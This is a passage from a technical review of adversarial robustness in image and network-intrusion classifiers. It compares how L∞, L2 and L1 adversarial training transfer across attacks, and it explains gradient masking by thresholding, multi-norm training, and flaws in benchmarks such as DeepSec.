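In the linear picture from the section on geometry, this means the network's sensitivity became concentrated in fewer pixels. A linear classifier that relies equally on k pixels has an L2 distance √k times its L∞ distance. The undefended network's median L2 distance is about 14 times its median L∞ distance (1.1/0.08), which corresponds to about 190 pixels. For the PGD-trained network, the ratio is about 4 (1.4/0.34), which corresponds to about 17 pixels. Neither network is linear, so the pixel counts are only a rough guide, but they differ by a factor of eleven.

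PGD training made the network less robust to changes in a small number of pixels. The best attack of this kind fooled the PGD-trained network on half of the images by changing 4 pixels or fewer, while the undefended network required 9. Random black and white specks fooled the PGD-trained network at a median of 13.5 changed pixels and the undefended network at a median of 44. These results agree with the poor results under pepper and impulse noise in the previous section.

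Schott and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on images with every pixel rounded to black or white, and rounded the test images the same way. This control adds a threshold without adversarial training. Rounding gave a median L∞ distance of 0.34, the same as PGD training, but accuracy at L∞ budget 0.3 was lower (64% compared with 88%). The median L2 distance was 0.9 and accuracy at L2 length 1.5 was 3%, both slightly worse than for the undefended network. A threshold can therefore provide much of the L∞ robustness on MNIST without adding any in L2.

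The same control shows why the Boundary Attack can't replace L2 BIM. On the network with rounded inputs, the Boundary Attack found a median perturbation of 3.3 and left 84% of images correctly classified at length 1.5, while L2 BIM found a median of 1.0 and left 11%. L2 BIM succeeded because Schott and colleagues calculated the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there, which gave the attack a usable direction. Each attack failed on one of the two networks, so a study that relies on only one of them could be wrong by more than 50 percentage points.

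### Why L2 attacks lose the gradient on MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explain why PGD works on this kind of network in L∞ but not in L2. They inspected the first layer of the PGD-trained MNIST network and found that nearly all its filters had very small weights. Three filters each had a single large weight, which made them act as thresholds on individual pixels:

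z = ReLU(a · (x − 0.3))  or  z = ReLU(a · (x − 0.7))

Here x is a pixel's value and a is a positive constant. The first filter outputs zero for pixel values up to 0.3 and rises above that, and the second does the same with a threshold of 0.7.

MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so an L∞ attack with budget 0.3 never switches either filter on or off. Within this budget, the loss is flat but smooth, and PGD can follow its gradient.

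An L2 attack can push individual pixels past 0.3, but with a budget of 2 it can raise at most 44 of the image's 784 pixels from black to the threshold. Spread evenly over the image, the same budget moves each pixel by only 0.07. The attack therefore has to target pixels that would matter once they crossed the threshold, but the filter's gradient doesn't identify them because it is zero for every black pixel. L2 BIM instead follows the weak gradient from the small-weight filters. Restarting from random points doesn't help much, since a random L2 perturbation of this length is also spread thinly over the image.

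The Boundary Attack avoids the problem because it starts from an image that is already misclassified, with many pixels past the threshold, and then removes changes that aren't needed to keep the image misclassified.

Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss for two example images, varying the size of the perturbations from a gradient attack and a decision-based attack. The loss rose in sharp steps, and the decision-based attack caused an error in a direction perpendicular to the one the gradient attack explored. Other researchers had blamed the network's small gradients. Tramèr and Boneh object that small gradients would hinder L∞ attacks too, yet L∞ PGD seems to work well on this network. On their own L∞-trained network, accuracy was 98.5% under a decision-based L∞ attack and 91.1% under PGD, so there was no sign of gradient masking in the norm used for training.

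They then measured the effect at an L2 budget of 2 on 1,000 test images, with 100 steps and 40 restarts for PGD. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, repeated the comparison with a network of the same design, 200 steps and 10 restarts. All figures are robust accuracies, and the last column counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every L2 attack the researchers tried.

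| MNIST training | Source | L2 PGD | Boundary Attack | All L2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Tramèr and Boneh | 11.0% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| L∞ PGD | Tramèr and Boneh | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| L2 PGD | Tramèr and Boneh | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| L∞ PGD | Maini and colleagues | 68.8% | 18.2% | 13.6% |
| L2 PGD | Maini and colleagues | 69.2% | 81.4% | 69.2% |

Tramèr and Boneh's L∞-trained network is more robust than their L2-trained network when tested with L2 PGD alone, but it is 60 points behind when tested with all the L2 attacks. L∞ training achieved about 4% of the gain from L2 training, and with 1,000 images even that small gain could be partly chance.

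More computing power doesn't fix this, as PGD was still at 78.1% with forty restarts. The result also depends on the implementation. On their L∞-trained network, Maini and colleagues measured 68.8% with their own implementation of L2 PGD and 88.9% with Foolbox's.

In the L2 PGD column, the L∞-trained network has a lower loss than the L2-trained one, so thresholds would also have been a good way to lower the training loss in L2 training. L2 training could therefore have produced the same masked gradients, but it reached a different solution that happened to be much more robust to attacks not used in training.

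Maini and colleagues also examined their networks' first-layer filters and found single-weight filters in the L∞-trained network but not in the networks trained on L2 or L1 attacks. Networks with more of these filters were easier to fool with decision-based attacks. This is a correlation across a few networks, but together with Schott and colleagues' rounding experiment, it makes thresholding a convincing explanation for the MNIST results.

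Schott and colleagues describe the PGD-trained network as overfitted to L∞. Tramèr and Boneh consider this "somewhat unfair", because the network resists exactly the perturbations it was trained to resist. Both descriptions fit the data, but L∞ training on MNIST provides very little protection against L2 attacks.

### When two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that for some data, robustness to one type of perturbation rules out robustness to another. Their data model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example has one strong feature and many weak ones:

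x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

xᵢ = yη + standard Gaussian noise, for i = 1, …, d, with η = α/√d

The strong feature x₀ often predicts the class correctly by itself. Each weak feature gives almost no information about the class, but the sum of many weak features can be very informative.

An L∞ attack with budget 2η can shift every weak feature by 2η, making them all indicate the wrong class. If d is large, this budget is too small to reverse x₀. An L1 attack with budget 2 can reverse x₀ but can't shift all the weak features by 2η.

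After the L∞ attack on a positive example, the strong feature still points to the positive class, but the weak features now point to the negative class. After the L1 attack on a negative example, the strong feature is reversed and points to the positive class, while the weak features still point to the negative class. These perturbed examples come from the same distribution but have opposite labels, so a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to exactly 100%. Averaged over the two perturbation types, robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

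The theorem covers the pair L∞ and L1. Tramèr and Boneh extend it to other pairs of dual norms, Lp and Lq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2. They also prove a slightly weaker version for L∞ perturbations with small rotations and shifts of the image. L2 is its own dual, so the theorem doesn't cover the pair L∞ and L2. Tramèr and Boneh report that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had already shown a trade-off for that pair, using data on two concentric spheres.

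A small extra step, which isn't part of the theorem, gives an L2 version in the same data model. The L1 attack changes a single feature by 2, so its L2 length is also 2, and the argument applies unchanged to an L2 budget of 2. Whether this amounts to a real conflict depends on α:

- If α = 4, a classifier that adds up the weak features keeps 97.7% accuracy under any L2 perturbation of length 2, but almost none under the L∞ attack. A classifier that uses only x₀ withstands the L∞ attack and fails completely under the L2 attack. Each kind of robustness is possible, but not both.
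- If α = 1, an L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can erase the whole difference between the classes. No classifier resists that attack, so there is no L2 robustness to give up.

L∞ and L2 robustness can therefore conflict, but the argument doesn't show that they must for photographs or handwritten digits. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge this limit of their theorem, because their data model is much simpler than real images. They suggest that relying on superficial patterns that resemble the weak features may make networks vulnerable. The MNIST results are consistent with a conflict, but they could equally occur because training found thresholds when a better solution exists. Schott and colleagues built a classifier with a separate generative model for each digit. It had 99.0% accuracy on clean images and an L2 median of 2.3, but only 8% accuracy against L∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3. A version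 with rounded inputs had a higher L∞ accuracy of 77%, but a lower L2 median of 1.3.

### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 gives a much better result for L∞ training. Maini and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks, each on PGD in a different norm, and tested them on 1,000 images. Most attacks had 10 random restarts, and L2 PGD ran for 500 steps. The set of L2 attacks included L2 PGD, DeepFool, DDN and the Boundary Attack. (One of their tables prints the L2 budget as 0.05, but the text and the attack settings give 0.5.)

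| Training | Clean images | L∞, ε = 0.03 | L2, ε = 0.5 | L1, ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ PGD | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% |
| L2 PGD | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% |
| L1 PGD | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Under L2 attacks, the L∞-trained network has an accuracy of 57.3%, which is 4.3 points below that of the L2-trained network. Both networks keep about 69% of their clean accuracy, so the L∞-trained network's lower accuracy on clean images accounts for the whole gap. Croce and Hein reported a similar accuracy, 59.8%, for another L∞-trained network at the same L2 budget.

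The table doesn't include an undefended network, so it doesn't show exactly how much of the possible gain L∞ training achieved. If an undefended network had an accuracy of zero under these attacks, L∞ training would have achieved 93% of the gain from L2 training. If it had 30% accuracy, the share would still be 86%. On MNIST the share was about 4%.

Most of this robustness appears to be genuine. For the L∞-trained network, the individual L2 attacks gave these accuracies:

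| L2 attack, ε = 0.5 | L∞-trained network |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 82.2% |
| Boundary Attack | 65.5% |
| DeepFool | 62.2% |
| L2 PGD, Foolbox | 61.6% |
| DDN | 60.0% |
| L2 PGD, Maini and colleagues | 59.0% |
| All L2 attacks | 57.3% |

Here L2 PGD is the strongest single attack, and accuracy under it is within two points of the combined result. The Boundary Attack is weaker, and noise with the same L2 norm lowers accuracy only about one point below its clean level. One would expect this pattern if the gradients were useful to the attack. It also fits the explanation for MNIST, since thresholding isn't practical for photographs.

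Transfer from L2 training to L∞ attacks was weaker. The L2-trained network had 28.3% accuracy under the L∞ attack, compared with 50.7% for the L∞-trained network. For these two budgets, L∞ training was the safer choice for someone who expected both attacks. This doesn't show that L∞ training is better in general, because the budgets aren't equivalent. The largest perturbation allowed by the L∞ budget has an L2 norm more than three times the L2 budget.

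L∞ training left the CIFAR-10 network exposed to sparse perturbations. It had 16.0% accuracy under L1 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh found a similar 16.4% with smaller budgets in both norms, while their L1-trained network had 66.2% accuracy under the same L1 attack. An L2 attack of length 0.5 could in principle also concentrate on a few pixels, but evidently doing so didn't make it much stronger.

The L1-trained network in the first table shows that masked gradients aren't limited to MNIST. Its accuracy was 69.1% under Maini and colleagues' L1 PGD attack, which they had used to train it, and 7.9% under all L1 attacks. Under L2 attacks, its accuracy was 28.9% with their own PGD, 4.9% with Foolbox's PGD and 0.1% with DDN. An L2 BIM result can therefore overstate robustness on photographs too, if the network could defeat its training attack by masking its gradients. FGSM is a known example of such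 an attack, so an FGSM-trained network needs the same checks.

When a study reports only L2 BIM, a good result for an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network is probably a few points too high. For an L∞-trained MNIST network, it may be 50 points or more too high, and the only safe conclusion is that L2 BIM failed. Comparing L2 BIM with noise of the same kind, as in the table from Schott and colleagues, is an easy way to spot the worst cases.

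### ImageNet

There is less evidence on ImageNet. The L2 results of Rusak and colleagues in the previous section suggest that L∞ training also protects against L2 attacks there, as on CIFAR-10. Their L∞-trained ResNet-50 lost only about two points from its clean accuracy, while the ordinary network lost more than 30.

But the L2 budget of 0.12 is tiny for an image of that size, and the result could be quite different at larger budgets. The tests also didn't rule out masked gradients. None of the studies in this section tests an L∞-trained ImageNet network with a full set of L2 attacks, although such tests may exist elsewhere.

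### Training on several norms at once

A developer who wants L2 robustness doesn't have to rely on transfer. Adversarial training can include L2 attacks directly, alongside L∞ attacks, and researchers have tried three ways of combining them:

- **Worst attack.** For each training image, run a separate attack in each norm and train on the result with the highest loss.
- **All attacks.** Run the same separate attacks and train on all the results.
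- **Multi steepest descent.** Build one perturbation and choose between the norms at every step.

Tramèr and Boneh introduced the first two, and Maini and colleagues introduced the third, multi steepest descent. At each iteration, multi steepest descent computes the gradient once and tries three steps from the current point, one each for L∞, L2 and L1. It projects each candidate back into the budget for its norm and continues from the one with the highest loss. One step might follow the L∞ direction and the next the L2 direction, so the attack can reach points that three separate attacks wouldn't find.

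The table gives Maini and colleagues' robust accuracies. The budgets are the same as before, with L∞ = 0.3, L2 = 2 and L1 = 10 on MNIST, and L∞ = 0.03, L2 = 0.5 and L1 = 12 on CIFAR-10. "Any" counts only the images that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks in all three norms.

| Training | MNIST L∞ | MNIST L2 | MNIST any | CIFAR-10 L∞ | CIFAR-10 L2 | CIFAR-10 any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
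| L∞ only | 90.3% | 13.6% | 3.7% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 15.6% |
| Worst attack | 51.0% | 61.9% | 42.1% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 34.9% |
| All attacks | 65.2% | 60.1% | 34.9% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 62.7% | 67.9% | 58.4% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 47.0% |

On CIFAR-10, multi steepest descent lowers L∞ accuracy by 2.7 points and clean accuracy by about two, but it raises L2 accuracy by 7 points and L1 accuracy by 37, from 16.0% to 53.0%. Its L2 accuracy is even slightly higher than that of the network trained on L2 alone. The L1 training may help because surviving both L1 and L∞ attacks guarantees some L2 robustness, as the bound in the section on geometry shows.

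L2 robustness requires a larger sacrifice of L∞ accuracy on MNIST, where multi steepest descent loses almost 28 points in L∞ and gains 54 in L2. The other two methods do worse, partly because their networks again learn to threshold their inputs. Tramèr and Boneh found that this thresholding masked the gradients for the L2 and L1 attacks used to train their networks on all three norms. Their worst-attack network had 75.7% accuracy under L2 PGD but 56.0% under all L2 attacks. A network trained on a strong gradient attack can therefore still learn to mask the gradients that the attack uses.

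The simpler methods were also hard to tune. On MNIST, only 10% of the worst-attack settings that Maini and colleagues tried gave more than 40% accuracy against gradient attacks in all three norms and the Pointwise Attack, while about 40% of the multi steepest descent runs gave more than 50% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the researchers had to shrink the L2 training budget from 0.5 to 0.3 to get good results from the simpler methods.

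Running a separate attack for each norm also multiplies the computation needed for training. On CIFAR-10, L∞ training took 40 attack steps per image, while the two simpler methods took 140 (40 for L∞ and 50 each for L2 and L1). Multi steepest descent took 50 steps, but each step also required measuring the loss at three candidate points.

An attacker could also mix norms, for example by combining a weaker L∞ perturbation with a weaker L1 perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this doesn't help against a linear classifier that already resists both. On their CIFAR-10 network, the mixed attack lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

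### Recent evaluation methods

Most L2 figures in this section come from sets of attacks chosen by hand between 2018 and 2020, and methods have improved since then. The usual standard is now AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that the public benchmark RobustBench uses to rank defences. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap between AutoAttack's results and the true worst case is unknown. They run a large pool of attacks that each search for the smallest successful perturbation, and use the smallest one found for each image as a reference. They then choose a smaller set of attacks that comes close to this reference within a fixed number of queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network.

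These sets were tested on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences that had not been used to build them. In L2, a set with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. L2 accuracy measured with AutoAttack may therefore be somewhat too high, and accuracy measured with L2 BIM alone is likely to be even higher.

The quality of the reference is limited by the attacks in the pool. Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation usually follow gradients, and a pool of only gradient-based attacks could miss the errors that the Boundary Attack found on MNIST. Adding one decision-based attack would guard against this.

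Scionis and colleagues also found that rankings depend heavily on the budget. When they used L2 budgets other than RobustBench's standard one on CIFAR-10, 17 defences changed rank by at least five places. The near tie between L∞ and L2 training in Maini and colleagues' results applies to a budget of 0.5, and one network could be clearly more robust at 0.25 or 1. None of the studies in this section provides a full curve of accuracy against L2 budget for an L∞-trained network using these newer attacks, although RobustBench's public models would make one fairly easy to produce.

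## Large tables of attacks against defences

A large table of attacks against defences has a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack. Each column shows how the gains transferred from other training attacks compare with the gain from training directly against the test attack. Comparing rows shows whether transfer works equally well in both directions. Researchers rely on such tables because they have no theory to use instead. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, states that little is understood about which other attacks a defence will withstand once it withstands one.

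Tables are also easy to misread. Each cell depends on the perturbation budget and the attack's settings, and often comes from a single run. An average over cells can hide a complete failure. The CIFAR-10 network that Maini and colleagues trained against L∞ attacks averaged 41.3% accuracy under L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, but it classified only 15.6% of images correctly under all three.

### Five types of attack on ImageNet

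Kang, Sun and colleagues built a large table for *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them in five ways: with L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, an attack that changes the coefficients a JPEG file uses to store an image, and elastic deformation, which bends the image by moving its pixels short distances.

| Attack | What the budget limits | Smallest budget | Largest budget | Steps in training / testing |
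|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest change to a pixel value | 1 | 32 | 10 / 50 |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the change | 150 | 4,800 | 10 / 50 |
| L1 | sum of all changes | 9,562.5 | 612,000 | 10 / 50 |
| JPEG | largest change to a coefficient | 0.03125 | 1 | 10 / 50 |
| Elastic | distance a pixel moves | 0.25 | 16 | 30 / 100 |

The first three rows use the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Each budget is double the one before, and each attack type has six or seven budgets. The "32 attacks" in the paper are five attack types at different strengths. The researchers trained networks at the same 32 settings, so the full grid has about a thousand cells.

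The budgets follow two rules. At the smallest budget, adversarial training should barely reduce accuracy on clean images. At the largest, the attack should either greatly reduce the accuracy of adversarially trained networks or change the images enough to confuse people. These rules ensure that the table covers weak and strong versions of every attack, but they don't make an L∞ budget of 8 equivalent to any particular L2 budget.

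Kang and colleagues compared L∞ training at budgets from 1 to 16 with L2 training at budgets from 300 to 4,800. The L2-trained networks were slightly less accurate than the L∞-trained ones under L∞ attacks, but more accurate under every other attack type, including L2.

This seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 results of Maini and colleagues, whose L2-trained network was more than 22 points behind under L∞ attacks. The training budgets may explain much of the difference. On images of this size, a corner of the L∞ box with half-width 1 is an L2 distance of 388 from its centre, and the matching L2 budget of 300 is 77% of that. In their experiment, the L2 budget was about 30% of the distance to the corner. A network trained on longer L2 perturbations should be more robust to L∞ attacks.

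Kang and colleagues argue that their result doesn't depend on how they paired the budgets, because it holds at every budget where L∞ training helps. Against the stronger half of the attacks, a single network trained with L2 at budget 4,800 roughly matched or beat the best L∞-trained network for each attack. Their argument is reasonable for ImageNet, but it doesn't show that L2 training at a small budget would also beat L∞ training.

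The L2 attacks have budgets from 0.59 to 18.8 on the 0-to-1 scale. Rusak and colleagues had tested an L∞-trained ImageNet network only at 0.12, so this table adds larger budgets. But the accuracies aren't comparable with most others in this report because each attack aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, as Ford and colleagues showed with an ImageNet example. Kang and colleagues didn't test decision-based attacks or additive noise.

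Elastic training did the clearest harm. At budgets of 4 and above, it generally raised accuracy under elastic attacks of that size but lowered accuracy under all the other types. Smaller training budgets didn't have this effect, so a study that used only one small budget would have missed it. The paper doesn't explain the harm, but Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to L∞ perturbations can conflict with robustness to small shifts and rotations, and an elastic deformation is a set of small local shifts. The reported accuracies under elastic attacks may also be too high, because the researchers weren't confident that even 100 steps found the worst deformation.

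A follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), again found that L2 training gave more robustness across attack types than L∞ training, both on the same 100 ImageNet classes and on CIFAR-10. Training jointly on both norms added little. By contrast, Maini and colleagues got gains on CIFAR-10 by combining L∞, L2 and L1 attacks in training, though they also tested against different attacks.

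### How budgets can reverse a conclusion

Kang and colleagues demonstrated the problem by deliberately choosing bad ranges for their own results. They left out the small budgets for L1, JPEG and elastic attacks and the large budgets for L∞ and L2. In the reduced table, L1 appeared stronger than L∞, L2 and JPEG, and training on other attacks appeared to give almost no protection against elastic deformation. Neither was true of the full table, which included the weak elastic deformations that networks trained on other attacks did resist.

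*Not So Robust after All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2024) reports the CIFAR-10 accuracy of two PGD-trained ResNet-50 networks, one trained in each norm, at several perturbation budgets on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Test | L∞-trained | L2-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| L1 PGD, ε = 0.5 | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| L2 PGD, ε = 0.25 | 81.3% | 82.0% |
| L2 PGD, ε = 0.5 | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| L∞ PGD, ε = 0.025 | 68.3% | 54.0% |
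| L∞ PGD, ε = 0.25 | 5.2% | 6.0% |

Using the same budget for L2 and L∞ attacks can give misleading results. With a budget of 0.25 in both norms, the L∞-trained network would score 81.3% in L2 and 5.2% in L∞, which would suggest that L∞ training protects against other attacks but not L∞ ones. With budgets of 0.5 in L2 and 0.025 in L∞, the two scores are about the same.

The L1 result is just as misleading, because the attack has no effect at a budget of 0.5, but Maini and colleagues' L∞-trained network fell to 16.0% accuracy at an L1 budget of 12. Which of the two training methods does better also depends on the budget. Under L2 attacks they are practically tied at 0.25, but the L∞-trained network is almost nine points behind at 0.5.

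The number of attack steps also varies. Garaev and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of L2 PGD at a budget of 0.25, 100 steps at 0.5, and only 5 steps of L∞ PGD, so the L∞ figure of 68.3% may be too high. They also report 11.1% accuracy for the L∞-trained network under DeepFool with an L2 budget of 0.25. If DeepFool had stayed within that budget, L2 PGD would have missed errors on about 70% of the images. More likely, the DeepFool perturbations exceeded the budget, since the attack normally continues until the label changes.

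Garaev and colleagues conclude that L∞ attacks are much harder to resist than L2 attacks, but their measurements suggest that unequal perturbation budgets cause much of the difference. At a budget of 0.03, successful L∞ perturbations had L2 norms between 1.3 and 1.7, at least five times the 0.25 allowed in the L2 attack. They also suspect that the usual budgets are too large.

In the same experiment, they tested an ordinary network, which provides the baseline missing from Maini and colleagues' table. Each figure is the share of images an attack caused the network to misclassify.

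| Training | L2 PGD, ε = 0.25 | L∞ PGD, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86% | 96% |
| L∞ PGD | 10% | 44% |
| L2 PGD | 8% | 52% |

L∞ training achieved 76 of the 78 points that L2 training gained against the L2 attack, or 97%. Against the L∞ attack, L2 training achieved 44 of the 52 points that L∞ training gained, or 85%. These results cover only gradient attacks, so the true robustness may be lower. On CIFAR-10, however, Maini and colleagues' L∞-trained network scored less than two points lower against a larger set of attacks than against L2 PGD alone. This is good evidence that robustness transfers at small L2 budgets.

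The remaining L2 errors also fit the geometry. Garaev and colleagues divided the L2 length of each successful perturbation by its largest pixel change. For L2 attacks on the L∞-trained network, this ratio was at most 7.3, so a successful perturbation of length 0.25 must change some pixel value by at least 0.034, which is outside the usual training box of 8/255 (0.031). On the ordinary network the ratio reached 14.4, and some successful perturbations stayed inside the box. After L∞ training, the L2 attack seems to succeed only with perturbations concentrated enough to leave the box.

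### DeepSec and Carlini's critique

DeepSec is a platform that Ling, Ji and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. They rewrote many common attacks and defences to work through one interface. They then generated adversarial examples on an undefended network, tested each defended network on them and averaged the results. They concluded that a defence that resists stronger attacks may still fail against weaker ones. If this holds generally, resistance to PGD would be weak evidence of resistance to even a simple attack like additive noise.

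*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) calls DeepSec's goals laudable but its results "fundamentally flawed and misleading".

One of his examples bears on the claim about weaker attacks. It compares LLC, the one-step least-likely-class attack that Kurakin and colleagues used, with ILLC, its stronger, iterative version. Against DeepSec's PGD-trained network, ILLC fooled about 163 images and LLC about 52, although the reported success rate was lower for ILLC (16.3%) than for LLC (39%). The rates have different denominators because DeepSec tested defences only with examples that had already fooled the undefended network. From 1,000 images, LLC had produced 134 such examples and ILLC had produced 1,000.

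A network can resist a stronger attack and still be vulnerable to a weaker one if the two attacks search different sets of perturbations. For example, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resists PGD in L∞ but misclassifies most images with pepper noise. If both attacks search the same set, the stronger one missed errors that the weaker one found.

Carlini found that DeepSec's attacks were too weak as well. On MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.3, DeepSec reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM, while his own version reached 66% on the same network. DeepSec reported 75.6% for BIM and 82.4% for PGD, although earlier work had reported 100%.

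The platform's version of PGD training also departed from the original method in three ways:

- It trained on clean images as well as attacked ones.
- It used a small network, although the method needs a large one.
- It stopped after 20 passes through the data, when about 83 are needed for training to settle.

These differences may explain why DeepSec ranked a simpler form of adversarial training above PGD training, which contradicts other research.

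DeepSec gave no margins of error. When Carlini ran DeepSec's FGSM attack 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much variation, a difference between two single runs would have to be about 19 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and many differences in such a table are smaller.

DeepSec's averages combined different threat models. In effect, they described an attacker who picks L∞ 50% of the time, L2 45% and L0 (which limits how many values change) 5%, then chooses an attack at random. A real attacker would use whichever attack works. Some budgets were also meaningless. DeepSec tested MNIST at L∞ budgets up to 0.6, which is large enough to turn every image grey, and reported that an attacker with a budget of 0.6 did worse than one with 0.2.

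Not all of these objections apply to every use of the table. Carlini accepts that DeepSec's results may be evidence of whether adversarial examples transfer from undefended to defended networks. He also objects that DeepSec tested defences outside the threat models they were designed for without saying so. Studies of robustness transfer do this on purpose, which is fair if they say so. But DeepSec's figures can't show whether adversarial training protects against L2 attacks, because they don't come from attacks on the defended networks.

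*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an earlier version of the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, avoided several of these problems. It tested the defences using their authors' own code and trained networks, and it reported accuracy curves instead of averages over attacks.

### Security data

Tables for network traffic and malware include some of the same attacks, but their inputs are very different from images. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) tested 12 detectors on five security datasets, including CICIDS2017, which describes each network connection with 80 features. Most attacks had an L∞ budget of 0.05, but those that tend to change only a few features had an L1 budget of 1.

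The results for logistic regression, a linear classifier, show how much this choice matters. They come from a detector without adversarial training.

| Attack on logistic regression | Budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM and PGD | L∞, 0.05 | 6.2% |
| JSMA (changes the most influential features) | L1, 1 | 98.4% |
| DeepFool | L1, 1 | 98.4% |
| HopSkipJump (decision-based) | L1, 1 | 39.8% |
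| Boundary Attack (decision-based) | L1, 1 | 4.4% |

FGSM, BIM and PGD have identical success rates against logistic regression, as expected for a linear classifier. Zhang and colleagues call it the most robust of their models, but that is true only for some of the attacks. If JSMA stayed within its budget, the classifier's absolute weights sum to less than 20 times its largest weight, whereas evenly spread weights would reach the maximum of 80 times. Its weight is concentrated on relatively few features, so geometrically it should be weak against sparse changes. The Boundary Attack missed nearly all the errors that JSMA found within the same L1 budget, so a decision-based attack isn't reliable by itself here either.

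CARE also includes a cross-attack matrix, a table of detectors trained on one attack and tested on others. It covers FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), JSMA and three attacks that don't need gradients, along with three ways of training on several attacks at once. Zhang and colleagues report that training on one attack raised the defence's success rate against that attack above 95%, with little effect on ordinary detection, but gave weak protection against other attacks.

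BIM and PGD are among CARE's 15 attacks but not in the matrix, and there is no noise attack. C&W usually searches for a small L2 perturbation, but the researchers say they limited the perturbation in L∞ in the comparison of attacks. The matrix therefore doesn't directly test transfer to additive noise or L2 BIM.

A more recent study covers L2 attacks better but doesn't measure transfer between attacks. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested 15 network-intrusion detectors on eight attacks, including FGSM, PGD and an L2 version of C&W, but not BIM or noise. She generated all the examples on one neural network and tested the other detectors on them. On average, the share of malicious records that the detectors caught fell from 87% on clean data to 67% when the test set also included attacked records.

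A defence that combined several models with adversarial training cut the average attack success rate from 41% to 3%. It had been trained on examples of all eight attacks from the same neural network, with "adversarial" as a separate label. The low rate shows that the defence recognises familiar attacks, but not whether it would recognise new ones. Alatawi limits her claims to attacks that transfer between models, which avoids one of the errors Carlini criticised in DeepSec.

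Alatawi also proposes a single robustness score:

score = (balanced accuracy + F1 − attack success rate + 1) / 3

Balanced accuracy averages the detection rates over the classes, and F1 combines missed detections with false alarms. Because the score is an average, good results on some measures can offset a poor result on another. A detector with 0.9 on both accuracy measures would score 0.8 even with a 40% attack success rate. The paper sensibly reports the separate figures too.

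Pixel norms make much less sense for network connection data. Pixel values share a scale, an attacker can change each one independently, and a small change is hard to see. Features of a network connection include durations, counts and yes-or-no flags, and researchers typically rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1. If the longest connection in the data lasts 1,000 seconds, an L∞ budget of 0.05 allows a change of 50 seconds. Adding one 2,000-second connection to the data would raise that to 100 seconds, even though the attacker could do no more than before.

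Random noise is even harder to interpret. Adding 0.1 to a yes-or-no flag creates a record that can't exist, and some features depend on others. CARE handles this with a remapping function, which changes only the features an attacker controls and recalculates those that depend on them. Afterwards, the perturbation may no longer have the length or distribution that the tester chose. Decision trees, which are common in this field, have no useful gradient, so L2 BIM can't run on them. The security tables therefore can't be used to predict results for images, though they support a general warning that training on one attack may not protect against another.

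### The exact combination

No published table seems to test models trained with FGSM, BIM and PGD on both additive noise and L2 BIM. The closest match for the training attacks is *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* (2023), which trains each of seven time series models separately with FGSM, BIM and PGD, for 21 training runs per dataset. BIM and PGD used five steps each. The paper presents this training as a defence against the same three attacks, so it doesn't cover additive noise or L2 attacks.

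The tables by Schott and colleagues on MNIST and by Maini and colleagues on CIFAR-10 match the test attacks most closely. Both include Gaussian noise and an iterative L2 attack on the same network, but they cover only PGD training, not FGSM or BIM training.

Foolbox has all the attacks needed to fill those gaps. The original noise attacks of Rauber and colleagues would give noise sizes instead of accuracies at a fixed budget. Anyone who builds the table should repeat each test several times and report the variation.

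## Which similarity between attacks predicts transfer

It seems natural to expect that training on one attack protects against similar attacks, but "similar" can mean several things. Two attacks can share an update rule or a norm, allow many of the same perturbations, push an image in nearly the same direction, or change a model's internal features in similar ways. A useful measure of similarity would have to match these earlier results:

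- FGSM training on CIFAR-10 can leave accuracy under PGD at zero.
- PGD training on CIFAR-10 gives most of the possible robustness to L2 attacks at the usual budget.
- PGD training on MNIST gives almost none.
- PGD training made a CIFAR-10 network more tolerant of Gaussian noise and an MNIST network less tolerant.

No measure that compares only the two attacks matches all of these. Measures that also use the trained model do better, but nobody seems to have shown that any of them predicts transfer well enough to replace a direct test.

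### Update rule and norm

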